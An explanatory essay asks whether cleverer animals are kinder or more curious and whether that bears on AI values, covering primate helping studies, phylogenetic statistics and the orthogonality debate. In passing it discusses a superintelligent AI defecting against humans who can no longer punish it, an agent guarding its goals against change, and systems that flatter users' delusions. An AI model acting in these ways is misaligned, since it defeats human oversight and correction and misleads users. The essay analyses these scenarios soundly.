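# Whether more intelligent animals are more cooperative, empathetic and curious, and what that would mean for AI values

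## The question and the ideas it rests on

Some writers on artificial intelligence think that more intelligent animals treat others better, and they base a forecast about AI on this. They argue that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and also warmer towards each other, and that humans are more intelligent than other mammals and sympathize more widely, including with strangers and other species. They conclude that a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, should be more benevolent still. The AI researcher Goertzel compares earthworms, reptiles, mammals and humans in this way in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, though he also counts on good design and a good upbringing for the machine. A related claim is that cleverer animals explore more, so a very intelligent machine would take an interest in the world and the creatures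 living in it.

The forecast depends on three questions. Do more intelligent species tend to be more cooperative, empathetic and curious? If they do, does intelligence itself produce concern for others, or does something else, such as a long childhood or life in groups, favour both? And would the same cause operate in a machine that engineers have built and trained?

Answering yes to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. If clever species are kinder because their mothers give long care to helpless young, that would give no reason to expect kindness from a machine that never had a mother or raised a child. If no such pattern exists among animals, the forecast would lose this support but could still come true for other reasons, for example because developers set out to make AI systems kind and succeed.

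### Ability and motive

An ability is something an agent can do, and a motive is something it is disposed to seek or avoid. In arguments about AI, "intelligence" usually means ability alone. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), for example, uses the word for skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. Skill at reading other people's feelings is also an ability, and a nurse and a swindler can both have it despite their different motives.

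Helping another animal takes both understanding and motivation. *Individual Goffin´s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, a study of parrots that pass tools to each other, lists what a helper needs in such a task. The helper must know that different tools do different jobs, recognise which one its partner needs now, and pick that one out of several. It must also be motivated to act on its partner's need. An animal may fail to help because it lacks any one of these, so the failure alone does not show whether understanding or motivation was missing.

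Two experiments with captive chimpanzees at Kyoto University's Primate Research Institute separate these explanations unusually well. Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka (2009), in *Chimpanzees Help Each Other upon Request*, placed pairs of chimpanzees in adjoining booths separated by a transparent wall with an opening in it. One chimpanzee needed a stick to rake in a container of juice, and the other needed a straw to drink through a small hole. The experimenters gave each the tool that the other needed. A chimpanzee got the tool it needed in 82% of trials when it asked, for instance by poking an arm through the opening, and in 23% when it did not. In 47 trials the chimpanzee with the stick watched its partner reach for the juice in vain, and it handed over the stick unasked in only 7 of them.

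Yamamoto, Humle and Tanaka, in *Chimpanzees’ flexible targeted helping based on an understanding of conspecifics’ goals* (a conspecific is a member of the same species), tested the possible explanation that chimpanzees do not understand what their partner is missing. This time, each of five helpers had a tray of seven objects, of which only the stick and the straw were useful. When the wall between the animals was clear, four of the five matched the tool they offered first to the task they could see next door. When the wall was opaque, they offered objects just as often, but their first offers no longer matched the task. The exception was Ayumu, who stood up, looked through a hole about a metre above the floor, and then chose correctly. The chimpanzees evidently understood the need when they could see it.

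In the clear-wall condition, 90% of the offers followed a request. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because partners made requests in 85% of the trials, leaving few chances to help unasked. The comparison in the earlier experiment, 82% against 23%, is stronger evidence. Together, the two studies suggest that the animal can see what another needs but usually doesn't help until asked.

Even help given on request can be interpreted in more than one way. Among the unrelated adult females in the 2009 experiment, the lower-ranking animal of each pair made 36 of the 48 transfers, and 32 of those 36 followed a request from her higher-ranking partner. She may have been helping, or she may have been giving way to a dominant animal. Melis, Warneken and colleagues, in *Chimpanzees help conspecifics obtain food and non-food items*, also found that the key trigger was the recipient's own efforts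 to reach the item or get the donor's attention. Other researchers doubt that such results show help, since a partner's movements may just draw an animal's attention to a device, which it then operates. Melis, Engelmann and Warneken (2018), in *Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct*, reject that explanation, while Jensen, Tennie and Call (2018), in *Reply to ‘Chimpanzee helping is real, not a byproduct’*, hold that the evidence does not clearly support helping. The dispute matters less to the distinction between ability and motive than it might seem, because if the sceptics are right, the gap between what chimpanzees understand and what they do for each other is even wider.

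### The motives and how researchers test them

"Kindness" covers several things that need not occur together. The broadest is cooperation, which means acting together, or at a cost to oneself, in a way that benefits others. A worker ant that feeds the colony's larvae cooperates, whatever it feels, if anything. Usage varies. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* (Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues, 2016) reserves the word for joint action by two or more animals, whereas evolutionary biologists define it by its effects on survival and reproduction.

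Prosocial behaviour is narrower. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024) counts an act as prosocial if it benefits another, the actor intends that benefit, and the actor could have done otherwise. The motive may be concern, hope of a return, or both. Prosociality is *proactive* when an animal gives a benefit unasked and without direct gain, and *reactive* when it helps in response to signs of need or a request. The chimpanzees that passed sticks and straws were mostly reactive. Marmosets and tamarins, small monkeys in which the whole group helps to raise the young, often act proactively. An adult calls the young and waits with food in its mouth or hand until one of them takes it.

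Empathy covers a range of capacities. The simplest is emotional contagion, in which an animal comes to share another's emotional state by perceiving it. The most complex are concern for the other and the ability to take its perspective. (Some authors, including Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, use "empathy" only for the shared emotion and call the concern "sympathy".) Contagion doesn't always lead to helping, because an animal that catches its neighbour's fear may run away. An animal may also help for reasons other than empathy, and those listed by Marshall-Pescini and colleagues include a general liking for company and a wish to stop others from pestering it.

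Curiosity is a drive to seek information even when there is no immediate reward. It is directed at the world, so an animal could be very curious without caring about its companions. A test of curiosity must not offer food. It must also account for neophobia, the avoidance of new objects, foods or places, because an animal that approaches a strange object may be eager to learn about it or may just be hard to frighten.

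Because an animal can have one of these motives without another, a high score on one is no evidence of a high score on another, and even two tests of the same motive can give different results. Kopp and colleagues collect several such cases. Chimpanzees share food in fairly natural settings, yet when they must choose between a tray that feeds only them and one that also feeds a partner, they show no preference for the second. Bonobos, close relatives of the chimpanzee, opened a door to let another bonobo in to food, and did so more readily for strangers than for acquaintances. In a different study, young bonobos held out a stick to a human who was reaching for it, then pulled it back. Swiss preschool children reliably chose to feed a partner only when their own side of the apparatus was empty; with food in front of them, they gave little or no attention to the partner's side. That task had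 measured where the children were looking, so nobody concludes from it that they lack generosity.

Nolte and Call (2021), in *Targeted helping and cooperation in zoo-living chimpanzees and bonobos*, included a check of this kind. In one condition the helper gained nothing by passing a tool, and in the other it earned a reward only by passing the right one. Pairs of female bonobos sometimes passed tools without a reward and consistently passed them when doing so earned one. The chimpanzees kept their tools in both conditions, apart from one mother who gave her daughter a tool twice. If an animal won't pass a tool even for its own benefit, something other than selfishness must be holding it back, so its refusal is poor evidence about its generosity.

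### How to compare species

Any comparison of intelligence and motives across species needs the same test for every species, a measure of intelligence, and a way to allow for shared ancestry.

The usual test of proactive prosociality is the group service test, which Kopp and colleagues recommend because it requires little understanding from the animal. An experimenter puts food on a sliding board outside the enclosure of a whole group. An animal can pull a handle to bring the food within reach of its companions, but gets none itself. In one control, the experimenter taps an empty board with a stick to see whether the animals pull merely because something has caught their attention. In the other, a barrier blocks access to the food to see whether they pull simply because they cannot resist. Pulling counts as help only when it is more frequent in the real test than in the controls. The primatologist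 Judith Burkart and her colleagues have given this kind of test to fifteen species of non-human primate.

Researchers would like the other axis to be general intelligence (*g*), a common factor behind performance on many different cognitive tasks. They seldom have measurements of *g* for many species, so they often use a proxy such as brain size, which is easier to measure but may track something else.

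Shared ancestry is the hardest part of comparing species. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) pointed out that ordinary correlation and regression treat species as independent data points, but they are not independent, because they share ancestors. Statistics that ignore this overstate how significant a result is.

| | Number of species | Average brain volume | Average helping score | Link between the two within the family |
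|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family A | 10 | 20 ml | 20% | none |
| Family B | 10 | 80 ml | 80% | none |

If the species within each family vary around these averages with standard deviations of 10 ml and 10 percentage points, a plot of all twenty species shows two clusters, one at the bottom left and one at the top right. The correlation across the twenty species is about 0.9. In an ordinary significance test, the probability of so strong a correlation arising by chance would be less than one in a million.

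The two families descend from one species that split long ago. On one branch, brains grew and helping became common, perhaps millions of years apart and for unrelated reasons, and ten descendants inherited both traits. The combination therefore arose only once. Anything else that separates the families, such as diet or fur colour, would correlate with helping just as well. Adding more species from the same two families would not fix this. *Unifying approaches from statistical genetics and phylogenetics for mapping phenotypes* calls this arrangement Felsenstein's "worst case" and simulates it with a hundred species on each side.

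Felsenstein's remedy was to compare differences between relatives, which biologists call independent contrasts. At each fork of the tree, one checks whether the branch with larger brains also helps more. Twenty species yield nineteen contrasts, nine within each family and one between the families. In the example, the eighteen contrasts within families show no link, and the whole correlation comes from the one between them. A *phylogenetic regression* applies the same reasoning in a single equation. It accounts for the tendency of close relatives to resemble each other, so ten similar cousins count for far less than ten species with separate histories. The method depends on an assumption about how traits change, usually that they drift gradually and at random, and it cannot make up for a shortage of independent evolutionary changes.

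Lewis (2026), in the university lecture *Independent Contrasts*, gives an even smaller example with two traits, X and Y, in four species. The values for X are 28, 32, 19 and 17, and those for Y are −96, −92, 140 and 146. The negative correlation is statistically significant (P = 0.034). But the first two species have similar values, and so do the last two. The species with more X has more Y in the first pair but less Y in the second. If each pair descends from a recent common ancestor, the correlation comes almost entirely from the single difference between the pairs.

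The comparison of reptiles, mammals and humans has the same weakness. Comparing reptiles with mammals gives only one independent contrast, no matter how many species are included, and mammals differ from reptiles in many ways besides intelligence, such as nursing their young. Comparing humans with other mammals adds one more. A species from a lineage that evolved large brains separately, such as parrots, crows or octopuses, provides more evidence than another dozen monkey species.

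### The orthogonality thesis and the three views

The orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom named, holds that an agent of almost any level of intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, meaning something it wants for its own sake. The thesis is about which minds are possible, so intelligence and benevolence could still be correlated among the minds that evolution and engineers actually produce.

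Readers often confuse the two claims, partly because statisticians use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on this confusion, reports a poll in which 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose the weaker reading, about what is possible. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered, but the polls show that someone who uses the term could mean either claim. Goertzel accepts that one could "in theory" pair great intelligence with a stupid value system, but denies that this tends to happen. Evidence from animals can bear only on the claim about what happens in practice. Finding a thousand species that were both clever and kind would not prove that a clever and unkind mind is impossible, though it might make one seem unlikely.

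There are three main views on the practical question. One is that greater intelligence tends to bring wider concern for others. Another is that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's goals, so a more capable agent is better at getting whatever it wants. The third is that motives come from a way of life, above all from caring for young and depending on a group, and that intelligence sometimes grows alongside those motives. Many of the researchers who run the animal experiments hold this third view. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues found no clear link in the primate studies between a species' closeness to humans and its readiness to help. They point instead to shared foraging and to allomaternal care, the care of young by individuals other than the mother.

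## The view that greater intelligence brings wider concern for others

People who hold this view usually claim that intelligence makes kindness likely rather than certain. They give several reasons, and one could be wrong even if the others are right. Some point to a pattern among animals. Others propose a mechanism, such as the rewards of cooperation, a habit of understanding others through oneself, or the force of moral argument. These mechanisms lead to different predictions about animals, and most of them give humans no special status.

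### The pattern among animals

Goertzel explains his ranking of worms, reptiles, mammals and humans by how widely each can empathize. He says greater general intelligence lets people empathize with beings unlike themselves. If he is right, a superintelligent machine could empathize with a still wider range of creatures, including humans.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) concedes that a brilliant mind could in theory have bad values. He points out that the laws of thermodynamics also allow a person's head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robotic chicken, and nobody worries about that. He thinks a superintelligent mind is very unlikely to devote itself to something as stupid as filling the universe with paperclips, Bostrom's well-known example. He accepts that human-friendly minds are a small fraction of the minds that could exist,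 but argues that engineers won't pick a mind at random. They will start from systems that people have designed and taught, and later systems will descend from those.

That is a good reply to anyone who infers danger from the number of possible unfriendly minds, but it explains an AI's values mostly by its upbringing rather than its intelligence. If an AI turns out kind because people taught it to be, the comparison with reptiles explains very little. Goertzel's evidence from language models has the same problem. He notes that training can influence how they behave, and he counts this as a sign that intelligence and values are intertwined. But this shows that developers can train values into a system, and they could presumably train in bad ones too.

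In his 2015 review, Goertzel tends to agree with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that a human-level AI with human-friendly goals would probably end up pursuing different ones if it were free to modify itself. He expects advanced minds to outgrow their goals much as children become interested in new things, which is partly why the paperclip story seems absurd to him. But if advanced minds outgrow their goals, they might also stop being kind.

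In an essay written after a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, Chaubard argues that we should base our expectations of an unknown superintelligence on the intelligent beings we can inspect: humans, dolphins, elephants and certain primates. He adds that more intelligent people tend to be more altruistic. But a list of intelligent animals that show empathy can't establish the pattern, because a test must also count intelligent animals that show little empathy and simple animals that show a lot. Differences among people don't establish it either, because whatever makes one person more generous than another may not be what separates humans from lizards.

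This argument depends more than the others for the view on a correlation across species. It would lose its support if the correlation disappeared once researchers accounted for shared ancestry.

### The golden rule as a winning strategy

Chaubard also suggests that such a pattern might exist because the golden rule, to treat others as you would like them to treat you, is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. In his view, sufficiently intelligent agents would discover this rule, so the greater danger would come from AI that was not intelligent enough.

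A simple repeated game between two players shows how far this works. Each round, a player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if neither does. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 5. After every round, they play another with probability *p*.

Unconditional cooperation is not an equilibrium in this game, because a player whose partner always cooperates earns 5 points a round by cheating and only 3 by cooperating. A strategy of cooperating until the other player cheats, then never cooperating again, can be stable. If both players follow it, each expects a total of 3/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of another round. A player who cheats gets 5 points at once and 1 point in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cheating therefore gains nothing as long as *p* is at least ½.

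So cooperation can benefit entirely selfish players, as long as they are likely to meet again. But mutual cheating is also an equilibrium, at any value of *p*, because a player who cooperates with someone who always cheats gets 0 instead of 1. Intelligence may help players find both equilibria without ensuring that they settle on the better one.

Retaliation must also hurt enough to deter cheating. Suppose one player is so strong that it still gets 4 points a round after the other stops cooperating. It then gains by cheating however long the game lasts, because it gets 5 points in the round when it cheats and 4 in each later round, instead of 3 a round for cooperating. A superintelligent AI might be in this position with humans. The mathematics supports treating others fairly when they can reward or punish you, and humans might no longer be able to do that to the AI.

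If the argument is right, we should expect more cooperation among clever species whose members meet often and can remember who cheated. But the argument doesn't require the animals to care about each other. If they cooperated only under threat and cheated whenever it was safe, that would still fit the game, but it would weaken the hope that Chaubard bases on it.

### Understanding others through oneself

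Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI companies OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, made another argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025. He suggested that humans empathize with animals because the brain saves effort by using the same circuit to understand itself and others. He mentioned mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when an animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. Since he expects future AI to be sentient, he thinks it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares about humans alone.

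To predict what someone will do after touching a hot stove, for example, a brain could store separate facts about how other people react to burns, or it could use its own pain system to simulate the other person's situation. The second method needs less machinery. It may also make the observer feel a little of the unpleasantness, which would be a reason to help. Chaubard argues similarly that an agent that can predict which actions would cause it pain or fear can apply the prediction to others, and he calls this empathy.

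The last step, from simulating a feeling to wanting to do something about it, is doubtful. A chess player can imagine the game from the opponent's side to find the opponent's best move without hoping the opponent will win. The Kyoto chimpanzees could evidently see which tool their partner needed, yet they seldom handed it over until asked.

Sutskever said that an AI that cares for sentient life "needs to be achieved", and he did not claim that care would arise by itself. He also believes that evolution gave people social desires, such as the wish for good standing, but he finds it mysterious how it did so. He rejects the guess that evolution marked a fixed location in the brain as the thing to care about, because people who lose half of their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half. If evolution had to add such desires separately, at least some social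 motives do not follow automatically from the ability to model other minds.

The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that there may one day be trillions of sentient AIs, so an AI that cared about sentient beings in general would care mostly about other AIs. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient beings might not be the best criterion, and added that people might not like the results if a very powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal. Using oneself as a model for understanding others may make the problem worse, because it works best for beings like oneself, and an AI would probably resemble other AIs more than it resembled us.

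The philosopher David Pearce makes a much stronger claim. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched. Pearce imagines a "full-spectrum superintelligence" with a generalised form of this condition. According to Qualia Computing's *Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?* (2019), such a mind would understand your thoughts and feelings better than you do, and it could not wantonly hurt you because it would feel your pain as its own. Pearce also treats indifference as a kind of ignorance. Qualia Computing's *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* (2016) quotes him as saying that a being which doesn't understand that others are as real as itself lacks basic knowledge, and that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant.

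The difficulty lies in those definitions, because Pearce separates full-spectrum superintelligence from "savant minds", which could be brilliant at engineering without feeling anything for anyone. His argument gives no reassurance about savants, which could be powerful enough to be dangerous. He gives a partial reply in *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, where he complains that IQ tests are "mind-blind" because they leave out the skill at reading minds that made one social primate so successful. He suggests that an AI without this skill may always be vulnerable to the cunning of "Machiavellian apes", meaning humans. But that reply assumes that humans use mind-reading to outwit others as well as to care for them. Pearce is also mainly forecasting what will become of humans and their descendants, rather than what AI companies will build. They are the "organic robots" that modify their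 own source code in the subtitle of *The Biointelligence Explosion* (Pearce, 2012).

If either man is right, species that are better at representing another's feelings from the inside should show more concern for others. That ability need not increase with general intelligence. A species that understood its companions' suffering well and ignored it would be evidence against Sutskever's view. It would be weaker evidence against Pearce's, because he could say that the species' understanding was incomplete.

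### Intelligence and values as one system

The orthogonality thesis assumes that one can at least imagine intelligence and goals as separate. Several critics deny this. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) lists belief in a "pure intelligence", free of emotion and bodily needs, among four fallacies of AI research. She draws on work in embodied cognition, which studies how thinking depends on having a body. Neuroscientists have found rich links between the brain structures that control thought and those that control sensing and movement, and many abstract concepts seem to rest on physical metaphors. In her view, the emotions and biases of social life, which people often regard as obstacles to reason, may be part of what makes intelligence possible.

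She applies this to the paperclip machine and to AI researcher Stuart Russell's example of a climate-control system whose plan for lowering carbon dioxide is to remove people. She says both stories seem to assume a machine with superhuman planning powers but no basic common sense. She concludes that it is "not at all clear" that intelligence can be separated from emotions, desires and a sense of self, and she leaves open how far it can.

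If intelligence can't be separated from emotion, a superintelligent machine would have emotions of some kind, but human emotions include resentment, pride and loyalty to one's own side. Mitchell gives a reason to expect feelings in every intelligent animal, but not to expect kinder feelings in the more intelligent ones, and she doesn't claim to.

A highly capable mind without emotions would be evidence against Mitchell's view, and today's language models may come close to being one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) says that their answers are nearly indistinguishable from those of a human expert with wide knowledge, and argues that they have no feelings or drives of their own. A defender of Mitchell could answer that the models acquired their common sense from people who did have feelings.

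Heylighen, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, agrees with that last point and gives an evolutionary explanation for why knowledge and values belong together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry avoids being poisoned. Following the psychologist Donald Campbell, he calls the sense of taste a vicarious selector, because it rejects a harmful action before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Selectors that evolved later work at a greater distance, so that an animal sees a thorn bush, expects pain and walks around it. In his account, the expectation is knowledge and the avoidance is a value, and they evolved together because both helped the animal survive.

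He then argues that no intelligence could work without values. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of some 60 turns, which gives 30⁶⁰, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible sequences. No computer could examine them all, and the real world has many more possibilities. An agent must therefore ignore nearly all of them and consider only the relevant ones, and he holds that its values determine which are relevant. Language models learned their values from human writing. He says that a model asked to design a system that maximizes paperclip production will never suggest using human flesh, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

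The chess example shows the limit of this reasoning, because chess programs already ignore almost all of those sequences by estimating which ones matter for winning. An agent needs some way to tell what is relevant to its goal, but that goal need not include anyone else's welfare. Human writing is also a mixed source, since it contains cruelty and fraud as well as condemnation of them.

Heylighen doesn't think that evolution makes intelligent animals kind. He writes that natural selection promotes selfishness and that competition for resources leads social animals to form dominance hierarchies. He thinks a more intelligent species has more complex values, but that all of them evolved because they helped its members survive and reproduce. He is optimistic about AI because it did not evolve in this way. Developers and users select AI systems for usefulness, and the systems absorb human ethics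 from text. This training leads them to favour humans in particular. However, he warns that a system selected to please may flatter people with delusions and make the delusions worse, and that people with bad intentions can misuse a helpful system.

In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022), the biologist Michael Levin and his four co-authors tie intelligence more closely to care. They describe every agent by its "cognitive light cone", the stretch of space and time over which it can pursue goals. A bacterium seeks nearby sugar over the next few minutes, while a person may work for something that will happen after their death. They understand care as a concern to relieve stress, and argue that as the cone widens, an agent can take on the stress of more beings. They see the Buddhist vow to awaken for the sake of all sentient life as a practical way to increase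 intelligence, because it commits an agent to an unlimited range of problems.

An emperor who plans conquests for his great-grandchildren also has a wide cone, so the size of an agent's goals doesn't reveal whose stress it is trying to relieve. To test the idea on animals, researchers would have to measure the reach of a species' goals separately from its concern for others. Otherwise, the correlation would follow from the definitions. The proposal also reverses the usual forecast that greater intelligence brings care. If care drives intelligence, making a machine more intelligent might not make it care, so engineers who want a caring machine would have to start with care.

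### Reason and the expanding circle

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument that reasoning itself widens concern for others, in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). He accepts that evolution gave people concern for their relatives, for those who return favours and for their own group. But people who live together also have to justify their conduct to one another. "It's good for me" will not persuade a neighbour, so each has to offer reasons that others could accept, and such reasons give no one's interests extra weight. People who reason this way begin to see the boundary of their group as arbitrary, because if a neighbour's pain matters as much as their own, it is hard to explain why a foreigner's or an animal's should matter less. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, which may carry people further than they meant to go.

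Singer's mechanism depends on exchanging arguments, which other animals don't do, so it leads to no clear prediction about whether crows should be kinder than pigeons and can in effect be tested only on humans. Chaubard cites human history in support, saying that empathy and global cooperation have grown as human intelligence has increased. Yet most countries abolished slavery within a few generations, much too fast for evolution to have made people more intelligent. Singer can explain this better than Chaubard can, because good arguments accumulate even when brains stay the same. But wealth, trade and the political power of people who once had none can also grow without any change in brains, and these may have been major causes of abolition.

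Singer's argument also requires that reasoners want to justify themselves to others. People want this partly because they depend on each other's approval. A machine that depended on nobody could follow every step of the argument without wanting to act on it. Heylighen reports that language models seem to get better at moral reasoning as they get better at reasoning generally. That is encouraging about their ability, but it doesn't show what they would do when acting on the right answer meant giving something up. If skilled moral reasoners behaved no better than anyone else, that would be evidence against Singer's argument.

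An AI with the widest possible concern would give human interests the same weight as similar interests of other beings, so it might decide against humans when their interests were outweighed. An AI might also give some beings less than equal concern, as most people have done with the animals they eat.

### Curiosity

Elon Musk's argument relies on curiosity rather than empathy. When he launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he said the safest approach was to build a maximally curious AI that tries to understand the universe. He argued that such an AI would want to preserve humanity because the universe is far more interesting with humanity than without it.

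Unlike Pearce and Singer, Musk gives humans a special place, but as something worth studying. Interest does not guarantee good treatment, since a collector can find beetles fascinating and still kill them for display. Evidence that cleverer animals explore more, even when there is no food to gain, would fit his argument. Evidence that clever species avoid anything new, or that simple ones investigate everything, would weaken the case for a link between intelligence and curiosity. Even if the link exists, it would not show how curious animals treat what they find.

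Curiosity can also fade. Chaubard argues that intelligent beings get bored once they have mastered something. His examples are Bill Gates, who turned from software to global health, and the chess champion in the television series *The Queen's Gambit*, who looks for a life beyond chess. He uses this to argue that a superintelligence would not make paperclips forever. By the same reasoning, a machine that kept humans only because they interested it might lose interest once it understood them.

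## The view that intelligence leaves goals open

Musk, Goertzel and the others expect a very intelligent machine to share at least one motive with intelligent animals. Their main opponents trace those motives to the animals' history, and argue that a machine with a different history could lack all of them, no matter how intelligent it became. Bostrom is the best-known defender of this view, which is compatible with clever animals often being kind or curious.

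### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom first discusses people's habit of imagining human motives in minds that aren't human. He borrows Yudkowsky's example of old science-fiction magazines, which sometimes showed a bug-eyed alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and probably didn't consider whether a giant insect would.

Bostrom would expect an alien that had evolved to share some of our motives, such as those concerning food, injury, predators and offspring. If it belonged to an intelligent social species, it might also feel loyalty to its group, resent free-riders and care about its reputation. He says an AI need not care about any of these things, "not even to the slightest degree". Its only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and he thinks such an AI would be easier to create than one with human-like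 values.

Bostrom's main reason is that planning works the same way whatever the goal. A navigation program can find the quickest route to a hospital or to a house that the driver means to rob. He allows a few exceptions in extreme cases. A very simple mind might lack the memory for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

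Intelligence might limit an agent's goals if it brings true beliefs and some of those beliefs, such as the belief that cruelty is wrong, move anyone who holds them. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire. Knowing that a stranger is hungry leads to action only in someone who wants the stranger fed, or wants something else that feeding the stranger would bring. Many philosophers reject Hume's theory, but Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might become extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

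Bostrom also discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about pain in the ordinary way, except that he never minds pain that will come on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this irrational. Bostrom answers that the man could still be intelligent, because he could be excellent at predicting and planning.

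Someone who believes in objective moral truths could reply that a mind able to discover deep mathematics should also discover that some goals aren't worth pursuing. Bostrom can resist this only because he uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction and planning. This may look like settling the question by definition, but that skill would make a machine powerful, and a powerful machine without moral insight could still do enormous harm.

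Bostrom also answers Goertzel's expectation that advanced minds will outgrow their goals. An agent that wants many paperclips to exist next century will get more of them if its future self still wants paperclips, so it has a reason to protect that goal from change. This argument applies to an agent that can foresee and prevent changes to its goals. It gives little guidance about training, when developers are still shaping what the system wants.

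### Armstrong's version

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong (2013), then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, defends a more careful version of the orthogonality thesis. He concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be much less efficient. Others would cripple any agent that had them, for example because a full description of the goal would fill five planets. Apart from these exceptions, he claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. For machines that people could actually build, he makes the weaker claim that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals.

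He argues largely by working out what a critic would have to believe. If no superintelligence could have some goal, G, then a whole society that wanted to build one with that goal would have to fail, even with a million years and vast resources.

He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. Engineers could connect it to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI would ask the oracle what each of its options would lead to, then choose the best one for G. Together, the two would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. So a critic must hold that nobody could build an oracle, even though every superintelligence must be able to make such predictions for its own use.

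This is a strong argument against the claim that intelligence makes bad goals impossible. But it assumes that engineers can separate a system's ability to predict from its goals, which Mitchell and others doubt. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis*, Bennett (2025) argues that any agent needs a body of some kind and that every body favours some goals over others, so intelligence and goals are not independent. If different bodies favour different goals, though, Bennett's argument gives no general reason to expect kind ones.

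Armstrong concludes that intelligence alone will not guarantee good goals, so engineers must work to put them in. He expects, much as Goertzel does, that real AI systems will come from particular teams with particular aims, whose methods will probably focus on a small part of the range of possible goals.

### Investigating without being curious

Curiosity looks like a hard case for this view, because almost any agent needs to learn about the world to get what it wants. Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, responds in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* by distinguishing curiosity that people value for its own sake, the drive that evolution gave them, and a set of useful behaviours, such as noticing a surprise and attending to it until one can explain it. A capable AI will probably need the behaviours, but it doesn't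 follow that it will have the drive or value curiosity for its own sake.

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an agent could investigate things because it has calculated that the information is worth having, without delighting in discovery. They say that people who expect a superintelligence to be curious often assume that without this delight it would never investigate anything.

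Suppose an agent notices an odd patch of soil. Digging uses up 1 unit of whatever the agent values, and there is a 5% chance of finding something worth 40 units. The expected net gain is 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 1 unit, so the agent digs, even if it doesn't enjoy digging or wonder what is down there.

If the chance of a find falls to 2%, the expected result of digging is 0.02 × 40 − 1 = −0.2, and the agent walks on. A curious agent might still dig. If it values finding out at 0.5, whatever the answer, its expected gain is 0.3. Both agents would dig if the possible find alone justified it, so their behavior can differ only when it doesn't.

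This matters for Musk's argument because in the standard theory, as Bostrom explains, information is valuable only if it improves an agent's decisions. An agent that valued information only in this way would stop studying humans once the improvement no longer justified the effort. Soares adds that even an AI with a real curiosity drive could find more efficient ways to satisfy it than keeping humans around.

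Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculation could lead an agent to look at an odd patch of soil, though people may doubt this because the benefit is so hard to estimate. The agent could learn from experience that oddities are sometimes worth investigating, then adopt a policy of always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom and checking discoloured soil when that takes little effort. They also doubt that human curiosity is the best possible guide. Students, for example, often find the mathematics of lightning dull, although it is far more useful than stories about Thor.

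They also don't think such a mind would choose to become curious because curiosity is pleasant. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes. It could correctly foresee that changing itself to seek happiness would make it happy, and that it would never want to change back. It would still refuse to change, because there would be fewer cubes.

They think a superintelligence will most likely work by pure calculation, though they concede that language models might come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did. They are more confident that a superintelligence won't care about curiosity of the human kind. They base this largely on how many other ways a mind could do the same work. Goertzel's reply to Bostrom applies here too, because engineers won't pick one of those ways at random, and their methods may make some more likely than others.

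### Boredom, fairness and empathy

Yudkowsky and Soares treat boredom in the same way. Boredom leads people to try new things and sometimes find better ones. An agent can get the same benefit without boredom by calculating how long to try its options before settling on the best. In their example, a superintelligence that wants tasty cheesecake uses a million years and a galaxy's resources to try every plausible recipe. When further trials are no longer worthwhile, it makes the best cheesecake for the rest of time. It never tires of cheesecake and isn't making a mistake, whereas Chaubard thinks a superintelligence would tire of paperclips.

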